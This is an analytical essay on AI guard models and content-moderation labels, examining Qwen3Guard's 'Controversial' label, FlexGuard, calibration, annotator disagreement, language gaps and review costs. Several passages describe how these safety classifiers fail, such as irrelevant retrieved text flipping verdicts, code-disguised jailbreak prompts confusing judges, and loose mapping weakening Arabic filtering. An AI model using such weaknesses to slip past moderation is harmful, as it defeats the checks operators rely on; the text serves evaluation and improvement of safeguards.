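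Ding and colleagues describe the fall in Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts, from 83.0 to 67.1, as a sign that it can't adapt. Part of the fall comes from the benchmark, because F1 tends to drop when fewer items count as unsafe. If a model caught 85% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones under every cut-off, its F1 would still fall from 85 to 74. But FlexGuard's smaller drop, from 84.0 to 78.3, suggests that it is better at picking out the most severe prompts.

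But FlexGuard had an advantage, because Ding and colleagues used the same rubric to propose FlexBench's labels and to create FlexGuard's training scores. The same language model may have done both jobs, since the agreement figures for the proposed benchmark labels are identical to those for Doubao-1.6-Pro. The other guard models had learned to judge severity differently or not at all.

FlexGuard has no such lead on public benchmarks, which don't follow this rubric. Ding and colleagues report an average F1 of 84.02 on five prompt benchmarks for both FlexGuard and Qwen3Guard with loose mapping, though FlexGuard's individual scores average 84.16. BingoGuard, an older model that sorts unsafe content into a few levels of severity, averages 84.36. FlexGuard's threshold was tuned for each benchmark that had validation data, so the closest equivalent for Qwen3Guard is to choose the better mapping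 for each benchmark, which gives an average of 85.7.

### Is it the number that helps?

Ding and colleagues also trained simpler versions of FlexGuard to find out which parts of the method mattered. The table gives the average F1 over the three cut-offs.

| What the model learned from | Prompts | Responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Safe" and "unsafe" labels | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Random scores, low for safe texts and high for unsafe ones | 64.6 | 58.5 |
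| Scores from the rubric | 67.0 | 75.3 |
| Rubric scores, rescaled to fit the labels | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 80.3 |

The second version outputs a number, but its training scores don't reflect which unsafe texts are worse than others. It gains 0.3 points on prompts and loses 6.1 on responses. Results on responses improve only when a rubric adds severity to the training scores, which raises the average 10.7 points above the first version's. The rubric version's prompt figure is unreliable because the paper lists its worst score (73.1) as higher than its average.

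The experiment doesn't include a model that learned severity as a few labels instead of a score. Such a model could do well, since FlexBench has only three cut-offs. Four labels (benign, low, moderate, and high or extreme) would be enough to represent all of them, though three would not. The large gain is therefore better evidence for teaching guard models about severity than for using a scale of 0 to 100.

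### Can operators trust the probabilities?

An operator with a few hundred labelled examples can find a good threshold by trying several. Without examples, the operator has to treat the scores as probabilities, for instance by blocking any text with a score of at least 20%. That works only if the model is calibrated, so that about 20% of the texts it scores at 20% are unsafe. A model can rank texts well without being calibrated. For example, squaring every probability would leave the ranking and the AUPRC unchanged but turn 20% into 4%.

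Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping a model's verdicts by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size:

ECE = sum over groups of (group size / total) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose 60 of 100 verdicts have an average confidence of 95%, but only 80% of those 60 are correct. If average confidence matches accuracy for the other 40, the error is 0.6 × 15 = 9 percentage points.

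Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models and found most of them overconfident. The lowest average calibration errors were 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, for MD-Judge. WildGuard's error ranged from 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests to 33.8% on OpenAI's dataset. Some of that range probably reflects policy, since WildGuard is too strict for OpenAI's labels and many of its confident verdicts count as mistakes there. How well a model is calibrated can therefore depend on the operator's policy.

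Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the probabilities after training. One method, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant to make the probabilities less extreme. It only lowered WildGuard's average error on prompts from 14.4% to 14.0%. Another, contextual calibration, runs the guard model on a blank input and treats any leaning toward one label as bias. NVIDIA's permissive model gives a blank prompt a 47% chance of being unsafe, and the defensive model gives it 71%.

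Removing this bias multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by the same constant for every text, which has the same effect on verdicts as moving the threshold. Before the correction, the two models' calibration errors differed by up to 14.5 points on the seven prompt datasets. After it, the defensive model's errors were within 2.3 points of the uncorrected permissive model's on all seven. This is further evidence that training on opposite mappings of "Needs Caution" had mostly the same effect as moving the threshold, although models with similar calibration errors can still give different verdicts.

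Qwen3Guard ranks texts very well but has mediocre calibration. Lek and colleagues compared 13 guard models, running Qwen3Guard in strict mode. Its 8-billion-parameter version had the highest average AUPRC, 0.941, but a calibration error of 13.8%. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well a text fits each label instead of predicting the label directly, had an error of 8.8%. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard has a higher AUPRC than LLaDA-Guard (0.898 against 0.845) but a lower F1 at a threshold of 0.5 (68.9 against 77.6). It ranks these prompts better, but 0.5 is too low a threshold for it. Raising the threshold or using loose mapping can correct this.

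Moving the threshold does almost nothing for some guard models. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined a guard model for text and images that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. For 99.8% of items, the verdict had a probability of practically zero or one. When Na set the threshold so that the model flagged only 1% of harmless items, its recall fell to about a tenth of what it had been. FlexGuard also reasons first, but it can still give middling scores because it writes its score as a number. That number measures severity, so a score of 80 doesn't mean that a text has an 80% chance of being unsafe.

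Na's own model gives a probability without reasoning first, and its calibration error is only 4.3%. When Na set aside the half of the items with the least confident verdicts, the error rate on the other half was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% overall, so the rate among the items set aside must have been about 29%. An operator can therefore get a middle group of any size from a well-calibrated two-label model. The group will consist of the items with the least confident verdicts, whether or not people would disagree about them.

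### When operators disagree about categories

FlexBench assumes that operators differ only in how much severity they accept. But one of Ding and colleagues' motivating examples, adult content on X and Reddit, is a disagreement about which category of content to allow. Their rubric gives 75 to 80 points both to a response that describes a sexual act in detail and to one that calls for driving out a group of people. A platform that sets its threshold above 80 to allow the first also allows the second.

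FlexBench has seven harm categories, which an operator could allow or forbid in 2⁷ = 128 combinations. If all the content in a category had the same score and no two categories shared a score, a single threshold could produce only 8 of these combinations. Strict and loose mapping could produce 2 at most. A separate threshold for each category could produce all 128. Operators could set this up with FlexGuard because it reports categories, but a text that falls into several categories gets only one score, for its most harmful part. Wang and Li let operators switch off whole categories, so a creative-writing site, for example, could stop checking for political content.

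A threshold can also work well for one rule and badly for another. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests guard models on 27 rules based on the EU's AI Act, and Llama Guard 2's F1 ranges from 0.05 to 0.82 across them. An operator who tunes one threshold on a mixed sample might never notice the rules the model fails on. Separate thresholds for each rule would help with some of these, but not where the model's scores don't separate violations from harmless text.

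Other disagreements call for new rules. *SingGuard* (2026) and *YuFeng-XGuard* describe guard models whose operators can narrow or extend the existing categories, or add their own, without retraining. *DynaGuard* (2025) includes rules that are unrelated to harm, such as mentioning a company's 2024 award when a customer asks about reliability. No severity score covers a rule like that, so the operator has to write it out. A threshold can then set how certain the model must be that a text breaks the rule before it flags the text.

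## Do the middle labels capture genuine ambiguity?

No published study seems to have checked whether people disagree more about content labelled "Controversial" or "Needs Caution" than about other content. Indirect evidence suggests that the labels capture some genuine ambiguity but are also considerably affected by other factors. Language models classify items less consistently when human annotators disagree about them. But Qwen3Guard seems to label far more harmful prompts "Controversial" in Arabic and Japanese than in Spanish, and harmful prompts are unlikely to be that much more ambiguous in Arabic.

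If a middle label describes the content, informed people should disagree more about texts with that label than about other texts. Adding missing context should remove the label from many texts, but changing only the wording or the language should not affect it. The context test works for texts like the earlier front-door question, but not for ones like the limerick about baldness, which people can dispute even when they have all the facts.

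### What do safety raters disagree about?

Most safety datasets have three to five raters per item, which is too few to measure how divided people are. If 30% of people would call a reply unsafe, three randomly chosen raters would still all agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and the majority would vote "unsafe" 22% of the time.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected many more ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. In one set, 60 to 70 people from India and the United States rated each of 990 conversations. In the other, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers recruited this second group to balance age and ethnicity. They then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

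The raters answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" to each of 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply. Any "Yes" made a rater's overall verdict unsafe. If a rater gave no "Yes" but at least one "Unsure", the verdict was unsure. Just over 60% of the verdicts on the 350 conversations were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

We can't tell from these averages whether people disagreed about the same conversations, but Aroyo and colleagues report a high level of disagreement. Few verdicts were "unsure", so most of that disagreement must be between people who had made up their minds. The 6% is somewhat too low, because a rater who was unsure about several questions but answered "Yes" to one is counted as unsafe. Even so, asking people whether they are unsure, as NVIDIA's instructions for "Needs Caution" roughly did, looks like a poor way to find out what they disagree about.

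Compared with the DICES figure, the 13% of Aegis 2.0 items with a majority for "Needs Caution" also looks surprisingly high. If three annotators were each unsure about a random 6% of items, at least two of them would be unsure about the same item only 1% of the time. To reach 13% by chance, each would have to choose "Needs Caution" for about 23% of items. So either NVIDIA's annotators used the label very freely, or they tended to be unsure about the same texts. The second explanation would be good evidence that the label reflects something in the text, but counts of majority labels can't show which explanation is right.

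Trust and safety experts also judged the 350 DICES conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The reverse happened in 4%. Random errors would probably have been less lopsided, so the experts seem to have applied a stricter standard or noticed violations that the crowd missed.

DICES also has a middle label. Two members of the research team graded each conversation's degree of harm as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme, and they graded about a fifth as "debatable". Like Qwen's "severity levels", this scale places a label that describes disagreement between two that describe degrees of harm. Anyone could use the 104 votes to check whether people disagreed about the debatable conversations.

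Even a split vote can have several causes. Oesterling and colleagues fitted a simple set of rules to each DICES rater's verdicts and compared it with rules fitted to the experts'. Some raters had misread the task and marked a reply as unsafe because the user was hostile. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, a dispute that ShieldLM's researchers also found in their pilot study. A third group objected when the chatbot asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic.

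Some of the raters' judgments differed by age. In one conversation, a user argues that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replies warmly about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. A middle label that matched the DICES votes perfectly would therefore include disputes over values and unclear rules, along with some plain mistakes.

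### Asking for opinions or enforcing a policy

How much annotators disagree depends heavily on their instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive guidelines, under which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive guidelines, under which they all apply one policy. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive guidelines, while a platform training a model to enforce its rules needs prescriptive ones.

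They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with 60 annotators, whom they assigned at random to three groups of 20. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Instructions | Average agreement | κ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
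| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the definition and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The first row shows why percentages can mislead. An agreement of 73.9% sounds respectable, but a κ of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%. (The Aegis annotators' 74% isn't directly comparable, because they had many more categories to choose from.)

Detailed guidelines reduced disagreement from 26.1% to 6.3%. The short definition didn't reduce it, and the people who received it disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave their personal opinions. The experiment covers only hate speech, but it suggests that much apparent ambiguity disappears once an operator has a detailed policy, so a trained moderator may find it easy to classify a post that divides the public.

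Qwen's policy says that "Controversial" content may be judged differently across applications, so a fair test would need more than one policy. One group of annotators could apply the detailed rules of a children's service, and another group could apply those of a fiction site. If annotators agreed within each group but the two groups reached opposite verdicts, the verdict would depend on the policy. If annotators disagreed within both groups, the content would be ambiguous even to people who knew the rules.

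The Aegis instructions combine both approaches, since annotators had to apply fixed categories but also notice their own discomfort. Röttger and colleagues warn that if annotators' subjectivity isn't managed, the labels won't properly reflect people's beliefs or consistently follow one policy. They also object to reducing descriptive labels to a majority vote, because this discards minority views. A model trained on majority labels can't learn which votes were close, because the label is "unsafe" whether the vote was three to none or two to one.

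Majority labels can also change which model looks best. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes a 2023 contest to detect sexism in tweets, for which six people labelled each tweet. One team ranked first when the organisers scored single verdicts, but between 14th and 16th when they scored predictions of how the six votes would split.

### Can a model learn which items people dispute?

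Bazaid and Zubiaga tried to teach models about disagreement directly. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of the dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. The researchers then trained language models in three ways. One version learned the majority label. Another learned the share of votes, so a comment with two votes out of three had a target of two thirds. The third predicted each annotator's vote separately.

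Neither version trained on the votes could reliably identify the contested comments. Training on vote shares brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments but made them worse on unanimous ones. Three votes are a crude measure of disagreement and the dataset is small, so a larger dataset might work better. Still, these models learned from real human votes, whereas Qwen3Guard learned "Controversial" mainly from conflicts between two models.

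The study also shows how disagreements between models can differ from disagreements between people. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model, scored fairly close to the specially trained models overall but made the opposite kind of error. It tended to flag religious advice about modest clothing, while the trained models missed sexism that was only implied. If a developer applied the label "controversial" whenever two such models disagreed, it would cover some comments that all the annotators agreed on. The same may have happened with Qwen's strict and loose models, though they had more in common with each other than these models did.

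DICES would allow a direct test. If p is the share of raters who call a reply unsafe, the chance that two random raters disagree is approximately:

D = 2p(1 − p)

D is 0.50 when raters split evenly and 0.18 when nine in ten agree. Someone could run Qwen3Guard on the 350 conversations and compare the average D for each label. If the average were 0.45 for "Controversial" and 0.25 for the other two labels, "Controversial" would be marking real disputes. A stricter test would compare the "Controversial" conversations with an equal number that got middling scores from a two-label model. If average D were the same for both groups, the third label would identify disputes no better than an ordinary risk score.

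### Does context settle the doubtful cases?

Context affects people's safety judgments. In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) gave people the same queries in different contexts, and the answers differed significantly (p < 0.0001). According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *case bench*, a page of item-level results, the benchmark pairs each of 450 queries with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each pairing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the human majority about 89% of the time, so an AI model can use context fairly well.

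That p-value means the effect is very unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't measure the effect's size. The researchers also wrote the contexts to be safe or unsafe, and they didn't use a guard model's middle labels to choose the queries. The result shows that context can change a verdict, but not how many "Controversial" prompts could be resolved by adding context.

The prompts in *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) are better suited to that question. The benchmark has 115 tasks, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version that differ only in the user's apparent purpose. For example, a dual-use prompt might ask how to find the owner of a phone number. In the benign version, the user has found a lost phone, and in the malicious version, the user wants to track down a former partner who has cut off contact.

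Four annotators checked the prompts' labels. On average, they agreed with 97.8% of the dual-use labels and all of the benign and malicious ones. People can therefore agree that a prompt is ambiguous, even if they would disagree when forced to call it safe or unsafe. But GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked their intent before people saw them. Sets that still failed after revision were dropped, so the remaining prompts are unusually clear examples of ambiguity.

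Uppaal and colleagues used the benchmark to test chatbots' answers, but it would work for guard models too. If "Controversial" marks missing context, Qwen3Guard should apply it often to the dual-use versions and rarely to the other two. If it often applied the label to the benign versions, that would suggest the model is reacting to the topic.

More information won't settle every middle case. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) splits the middle into "warn", for a known hazard, and "review", for a missing fact. In its example, a user sends a picture of a fire. If the user asks for the elevator, the assistant should warn them and explain how to get out safely. Before recommending the fire extinguisher, the assistant has to find out what kind it is, because the label is illegible.

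Two annotators independently chose an action for each item. They agreed 86% of the time overall and 91% of the time when the choice was between "warn" and "review", so people can usually tell a known danger ("warn") from a missing fact ("review"). The test set includes 408 "warn" requests and 348 "review" requests. If a guard model gave both groups the same middle label, at least 54% of the label's uses would be correct but involve no missing fact. That share depends on how the researchers built the dataset, so it may be quite different in real traffic.

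He and colleagues also changed one part of a case at a time. A worn lifting sling calls for a warning if the user plans to lift something with it, but not if the user only wants to show it unloaded in a lesson. In other cases, they replaced a safety rule. Their guard model scored 70% on these, while Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model without this training, scored 18%. If a middle label stays the same after someone adds context, the model may therefore just have ignored the context.

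Some content looks safe until the evaluator knows who is asking. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, had evaluators rate AI advice on subjects such as health and finance. For highly vulnerable users, ratings of the same answers fell from 5 to 3 on a seven-point safety scale when the evaluators knew the users' circumstances. Advice to fast for a day, for example, may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A guard model given only the advice would have little basis for applying the middle label, so the label probably misses many cases in which context matters.

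Guard models often change their verdicts in response to irrelevant context, which should have no effect. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested guard models on prompts accompanied by retrieved documents, as in a chatbot that looks things up before answering. Adding five harmless documents changed the verdict on about 14% of safe prompts and a similar share of unsafe ones. The documents tended to push verdicts towards "safe". So if "Controversial" prompts became "Safe" after someone added the user's purpose, part of the change might come from the extra harmless text rather than the stated purpose. A good test would also measure the effect of adding an equally long but irrelevant passage, and subtract it.

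### Why does the gap between the mappings vary by language?

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes scores on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts. The table shows F1 for the 8-billion-parameter model in six languages and each language's share of the training data.

| Language | Strict mapping | Loose mapping | Gap | Share of training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 88.9 | 77.4 | 11.5 | 2.7% |
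| Italian | 88.0 | 74.7 | 13.3 | 2.7% |
| English | 92.1 | 74.8 | 17.3 | 21.9% |
| Chinese | 90.6 | 62.4 | 28.2 | 26.6% |
| Japanese | 91.3 | 53.9 | 37.4 | 4.8% |
| Arabic | 88.4 | 43.5 | 44.9 | 4.7% |

With strict mapping, the six scores differ by at most about 4 points, so the model detects harmful prompts about equally well in all of these languages. With loose mapping, Arabic scores 34 points below Spanish. The model evidently gives many harmful Arabic prompts the middle label instead of "Unsafe".

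F1 isn't linear, so the gaps don't translate directly into numbers of prompts. If the model never flagged a safe prompt, recall would be F1 / (2 − F1), with F1 as a fraction. Under that assumption, the model labelled about 17% of harmful Spanish prompts "Controversial", 26% of English ones, 47% of Japanese ones and 51% of Arabic ones. Real guard models flag some safe prompts, so these figures are rough.

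If the label depended only on the content, and the content were similar in every language, these shares should be similar too. A likely explanation for the difference is that the model rates the severity of insults and threats with less confidence in Arabic or Japanese, and uses the middle label when its confidence is low. In that case, "Controversial" partly describes the model's uncertainty.

But the prompts may not be equally serious across languages. What counts as a grave insult varies by culture, and different people may have judged each language's prompts. The amount of training data doesn't explain the pattern, since Spanish has a small share of the data and the smallest gap, while Chinese has the largest share and a bigger gap than English.

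The Qwen team also translated two English benchmarks, ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, into Chinese, which allows a closer comparison. On WildGuardTest, strict mapping scores higher than loose mapping by 3.3 points in English and 3.2 in Chinese. On ToxicChat, loose mapping scores higher by 13.9 points in English and 10.7 in Chinese. The model may have given the label to different prompts in each language, but the effect on the scores is similar. This suggests that the larger Chinese gap on RTP-LX comes at least partly from the prompts themselves. Translating these benchmarks into Arabic and Japanese would show whether the same is true for those languages.

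Comparing the three sizes of Qwen3Guard suggests where the Arabic gap may come from. From the smallest model to the largest, F1 on Arabic prompts rises by 12.7 points under strict mapping (75.7 to 88.4) but only by 4.1 under loose mapping (39.4 to 43.5). The larger model seems to detect more harmful prompts but label most of the additional ones "Controversial". The gap therefore grows as the model improves, whereas it should shrink if the label mainly reflected a lack of ability in Arabic. All three sizes probably learned this pattern from the same training labels. If the strict and loose models that produced those labels gave different labels to Arabic text unusually often, every Qwen3Guard model would have learned to treat such text as controversial.

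The language differences largely disappear for AI responses. On a multilingual set of responses, the 8-billion-parameter model's two mappings differ by at most 2 points in any reported language, and by only 0.3 points in Arabic. The RTP-LX gaps therefore don't come from a general inability to judge Arabic text.

### Would the verdict be the same a second time?

A label that describes the content should also stay the same after meaningless changes to the input. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested this with nine general-purpose language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, but no guard models. The models judged samples from six datasets, most of which the researchers had filtered for borderline items.

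In one test, the researchers asked a model the same question ten times, using settings meant to give the same answer each time. In another, they added a random string of 64 characters to the model's instructions and told the model to ignore it. They also reversed the order of two opposing arguments. None of these tests gave the models new information about the content, but the nine models changed their verdicts between 2% and 9% of the time on average. The random string changed 15% of safe-or-unsafe verdicts on Aegis items.

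A third label could make this problem worse, because a text can cross the line between "Safe" and "Controversial" or between "Controversial" and "Unsafe". But each change could also be less serious, since a text that moves between neighbouring labels hasn't gone from "Safe" to "Unsafe". The same experiment on Qwen3Guard would show how often texts enter or leave the middle group for no reason. Paraphrases are a harder test, and Uppaal and colleagues found that chatbots often handled dual-use prompts inconsistently after small changes in wording.

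*Jagged Judges* also provides some of the best available evidence that unstable verdicts are related to human disagreement. The researchers falsely told each model that three reviewers all disagreed with its verdict. The models then changed their safe-or-unsafe verdicts 37.0% of the time on WildGuard items where the human annotators had split two to one, compared with 26.6% where the annotators had been unanimous. The difference was about 10 to 15 percentage points at every level of pressure.

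This is a real difference, but a weak signal for any one item. Suppose annotators split on 20% of items. Among the items whose verdict changed, the share with a split would be:

(0.20 × 0.370) / (0.20 × 0.370 + 0.80 × 0.266) = 0.26

So a changed verdict would raise the chance that people had disagreed about an item only from 20% to 26%, and most changed verdicts would still be on items that people agreed on.

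Disagreement among the nine models was a better guide to instability. The smaller their majority before any pressure, the more often the models later changed their verdicts, with an average correlation of 0.59 in magnitude. Repeating the question to a single model gave a correlation of 0.42. This supports Qwen's idea of using conflicts between models to find borderline content. But Qwen's strict and loose models shared their training labels, so conflicts between them are probably less informative than conflicts among the nine models, which come from four companies.

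### Does it matter why a text is on the boundary?

A defender of the middle label could accept all of this and still argue that boundary cases are worth identifying, whatever their cause. People may disagree about the text, a fact may be missing, or the model may handle the language poorly. In each case, the automatic verdict is less reliable than usual, and the operator would want to know. The causes also overlap. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that models made more errors on comments that divided the annotators, so a label that tracks the model's uncertainty will also flag some text that people disagree about.

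This is a good argument for flagging uncertain verdicts, and someone who reads each flagged text can then find the cause. But it doesn't require a third label, since a two-label model's middling scores also identify boundary cases. The argument is also weaker when the operator applies one mapping to everything, which is the use the makers designed the labels for. An operator who chose the loose mapping to permit dark humour would also get a much weaker filter for Arabic speakers, catching only 28% of harmful prompts in Arabic by the rough estimate above, compared with about 63% in Spanish.

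An operator can check for this problem by comparing how often prompts in each language get the middle label in the operator's own traffic, then asking native speakers to judge a sample. If the speakers readily call most of the "Controversial" Arabic prompts unsafe, the operator could use strict mapping for Arabic and keep loose mapping for Spanish.

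## What happens to content that gets the middle label?

In the documented cases, software usually blocks content that gets the middle label. Mozilla's library for running guard models blocks "Controversial" content by default, and several research teams count "Controversial" responses as unsafe when they use Qwen3Guard as a judge. Few systems handle the label separately, such as by sending the content to a human reviewer, although review can cost much less than treating the label as either safe or unsafe.

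### What the defaults do

Qwen3Guard labels content but takes no action on it. In the design described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the operator's software determines whether to interrupt the conversation. Someone has to program how that software handles "Controversial" content, and many operators will probably keep their library's default.

Mozilla's any-guardrail library has a "strict" setting that is on by default and lets only "Safe" content pass, according to Mozilla's *qwen3 guard* page. *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, the page for the streaming version, lists the same default. If the operator turns the setting off, "Controversial" content also passes, but the result still includes the original label, so the operator can log these cases and read them later. If the library can't find a label in the model's output, it blocks the text.

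The library also converts the labels into risk scores of 0 for "Safe", 0.5 for "Controversial" and 1 for "Unsafe". Every "Controversial" text gets 0.5, however sure the model was, so the score isn't a probability. Blocking texts that score 0.5 or above is the same as strict mapping, and blocking only those that score 1 is the same as loose mapping, so the scores add no information to the labels.

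Mozilla's own tests suggest that the filter can block a lot of harmless content. It wrongly flagged 13% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 81% of those in OR-Bench, two datasets that measure false alarms on harmless prompts that look risky. Mozilla doesn't list the switch setting for these tests, and the other scores on the page don't make it clear. The F1 on OpenAI's dataset (0.80) is closer to Qwen's own results under loose mapping, but the F1 on Aegis (0.86) is closer to those under strict mapping for the default model.

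NVIDIA also chose the strict option when it put a guard model in front of Cosmos, its family of video-generating models. It used the defensive Aegis model, which was trained to treat "Needs Caution" as unsafe. An operator who adopts such a model also adopts this mapping and has no setting to change it.

### What else could an operator do?

A message can also go to a slower and more careful judge. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) describes a recipe of this kind from TypeSafe, the vendor of an AI judge called Jev. The judge answers four questions about each message, on jailbreaks, harmful requests, medical advice and self-harm, and rates its severity. If the probability for any question reaches 0.35, the message goes to review. At 0.70, the software blocks it or sends it to a support path, presumably for users in distress. A severity rating of 2 or more turns a review into a block. The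 recipe has no third label, but its two thresholds create a middle group with its own action.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, used both a stronger model and people to label a dataset of 37,660 AI responses to risky Chinese prompts. Three AI models labelled each response "safe", "unsafe" or "disputed", and their agreement determined what happened next:

| The three models | Next step | Share that people also checked |
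| --- | --- | --- |
| all agreed | the team accepted their label | 20% |
| split two to one | a fourth model, Opus 4.8, decided | 40% |
| gave three different labels | Opus 4.8 decided | 80% |

Three experts did the checking without seeing each other's labels, and their decision overrode the models'. This process was used to build a dataset, and a live service would have to do the same checking while the user waits. But it assigns human reviewers to cases where the models disagree, and an operator could similarly send "Controversial" prompts to human reviewers.

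After all this, only 465 responses (1.2%) were still "disputed". Of these, 365 came from two of the 21 methods that Yang and colleagues used to disguise prompts. Both methods hide the prompt or the answer in a code. The judges probably had trouble reading such text. If so, most of the remaining disputes were about what a response meant rather than whether it was acceptable, and a program that decoded the text first might have settled many of them.

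A reviewer can't supply missing facts either. A moderator who reads the earlier question about opening a front door without a key has no more information than the guard model had. Asking the user makes more sense because the user knows the facts, although a burglar could lie about them. The clearest examples of asking come from research. *SAFETY SENTRY*'s guard can stop an AI agent before it acts and ask a human, and the guard model that He and colleagues built has a separate "review" verdict for cases where a fact is missing.

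The AI can also answer cautiously, as ProsocialDialog's chatbots do. The Qwen team automated something similar for responses in progress by connecting the streaming version of Qwen3Guard to CARE, a system that holds back the latest 40 tokens. When the guard detects a problem, CARE deletes the recent text, has the model reflect on the risk, and lets it try again, up to five times. With Qwen3-4B answering without reasoning first, the share of safe responses rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average. The Qwen team writes that "unsafe" outputs trigger a retry but doesn't specify whether "Controversial" ones do. A retry would suit "Controversial" responses well, because the user would still get an answer after a short delay.

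### When is a review worth its cost?

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the answer for machines that read printed characters and could reject the ones they weren't sure of. Chow's rule compares the expected cost of each action. Let p be the probability that a text is unsafe. Suppose that allowing an unsafe text costs 10, blocking a safe one costs 2, and a review costs 0.5 and always gets the right answer. The expected costs are:

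- allow: 10p
- block: 2(1 − p)
- review: 0.5

Review has a lower expected loss than allowing the text if 10p > 0.5, which means p is above 0.05. It has a lower expected loss than blocking if 2(1 − p) > 0.5, which means p is below 0.75. The operator should therefore send the text to review when p is between 0.05 and 0.75. Without a review option, the operator should block the text when 2(1 − p) < 10p, which means p is above 2/12, or about 0.17.

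| p | Allow | Block | Review | Saved by having a review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.96 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 6.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |

Review reduces the expected loss most at p = 0.17, where allowing and blocking each have an expected loss of 1.67. If review itself carried a loss above 1.67, it would never be the best option.

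Without a third action for the middle label, the operator loses this saving, because loose mapping allows every middle text and strict mapping blocks every one. By the calculations in the section on accuracy, at most about 24% of Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" prompts are unsafe on ToxicChat, and at least about 67% are on Aegis. At 24%, the average cost per prompt is 2.40 under loose mapping, 1.52 under strict mapping and 0.50 with a review. At 67%, the costs are 6.70, 0.66 and 0.50, so a review is only slightly better than blocking.

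Strict mapping has a lower total penalty than loose mapping if 24% of middle-label prompts are unsafe, even though loose mapping has the higher F1 on ToxicChat. This is because the penalty, unlike F1, counts a missed unsafe prompt as five times as bad as a wrongly blocked safe one. If the true share on ToxicChat were below 17%, loose mapping would have the lower penalty.

Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range. If they got 5% of decisions wrong, the expected cost of a review would be:

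0.5 + 0.05 × (10p + 2(1 − p)) = 0.6 + 0.4p

A review would then be worthwhile only between about 0.06 and 0.58. The error rate would be much higher for prompts that nobody can judge from the text, so reviewing them might not be worthwhile. A review should easily be worthwhile for Arabic insults that Qwen3Guard labels "Controversial" but any native speaker can judge.

Volume is another obstacle to human review. Suppose a service gets a million prompts a day and the guard model gives 2% of them the middle label. FlexBench's annotators handled about 90 items an hour with a language model's help. At that rate, reviewing the 20,000 prompts would take 222 hours of work each day, or about 28 people working eight-hour shifts. Few users would wait for a review before getting an answer. A stronger model is faster and cheaper than human reviewers, but it may miss the same problems as the guard model.

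Chow's rule also works on probabilities, and a label may not cover the right range of them. With the costs above, a "Safe" text with a p of 0.08 should also go to review. An operator with calibrated scores can set the two cut-offs directly. TypeSafe's cut-offs of 0.35 and 0.70 would be best if a review cost 35% as much as a wrong allow and 30% as much as a wrong block. They therefore suit an operator who considers wrongly blocking a message slightly worse than letting a harmful one through, which is an odd preference for a safety filter. With the costs above, a cut-off of 0.35 would let through many messages that should be reviewed.

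TypeSafe's severity rule doesn't follow from the simple version of Chow's rule either. Wrongly allowing a more severe message does more harm, so the threshold for review is lower. Severity doesn't affect the choice between reviewing and blocking, because a perfect reviewer would never let the message through. Blocking severe messages without review makes sense only if reviewers make mistakes or the messages can do harm while they wait for review.

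### Training a chatbot with the verdicts

The Qwen team also used the labels as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a program scores a model's responses and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. The team trained Qwen3-4B on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, which include both direct and disguised requests. It kept only the prompts for which eight trial responses included both safe and unsafe ones, since the others would have taught the model little.

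The team tried two rewards. With the guard-only reward, a response earned 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the final answer "Safe", and 0 otherwise. This is strict mapping, because "Controversial" was treated the same as "Unsafe".

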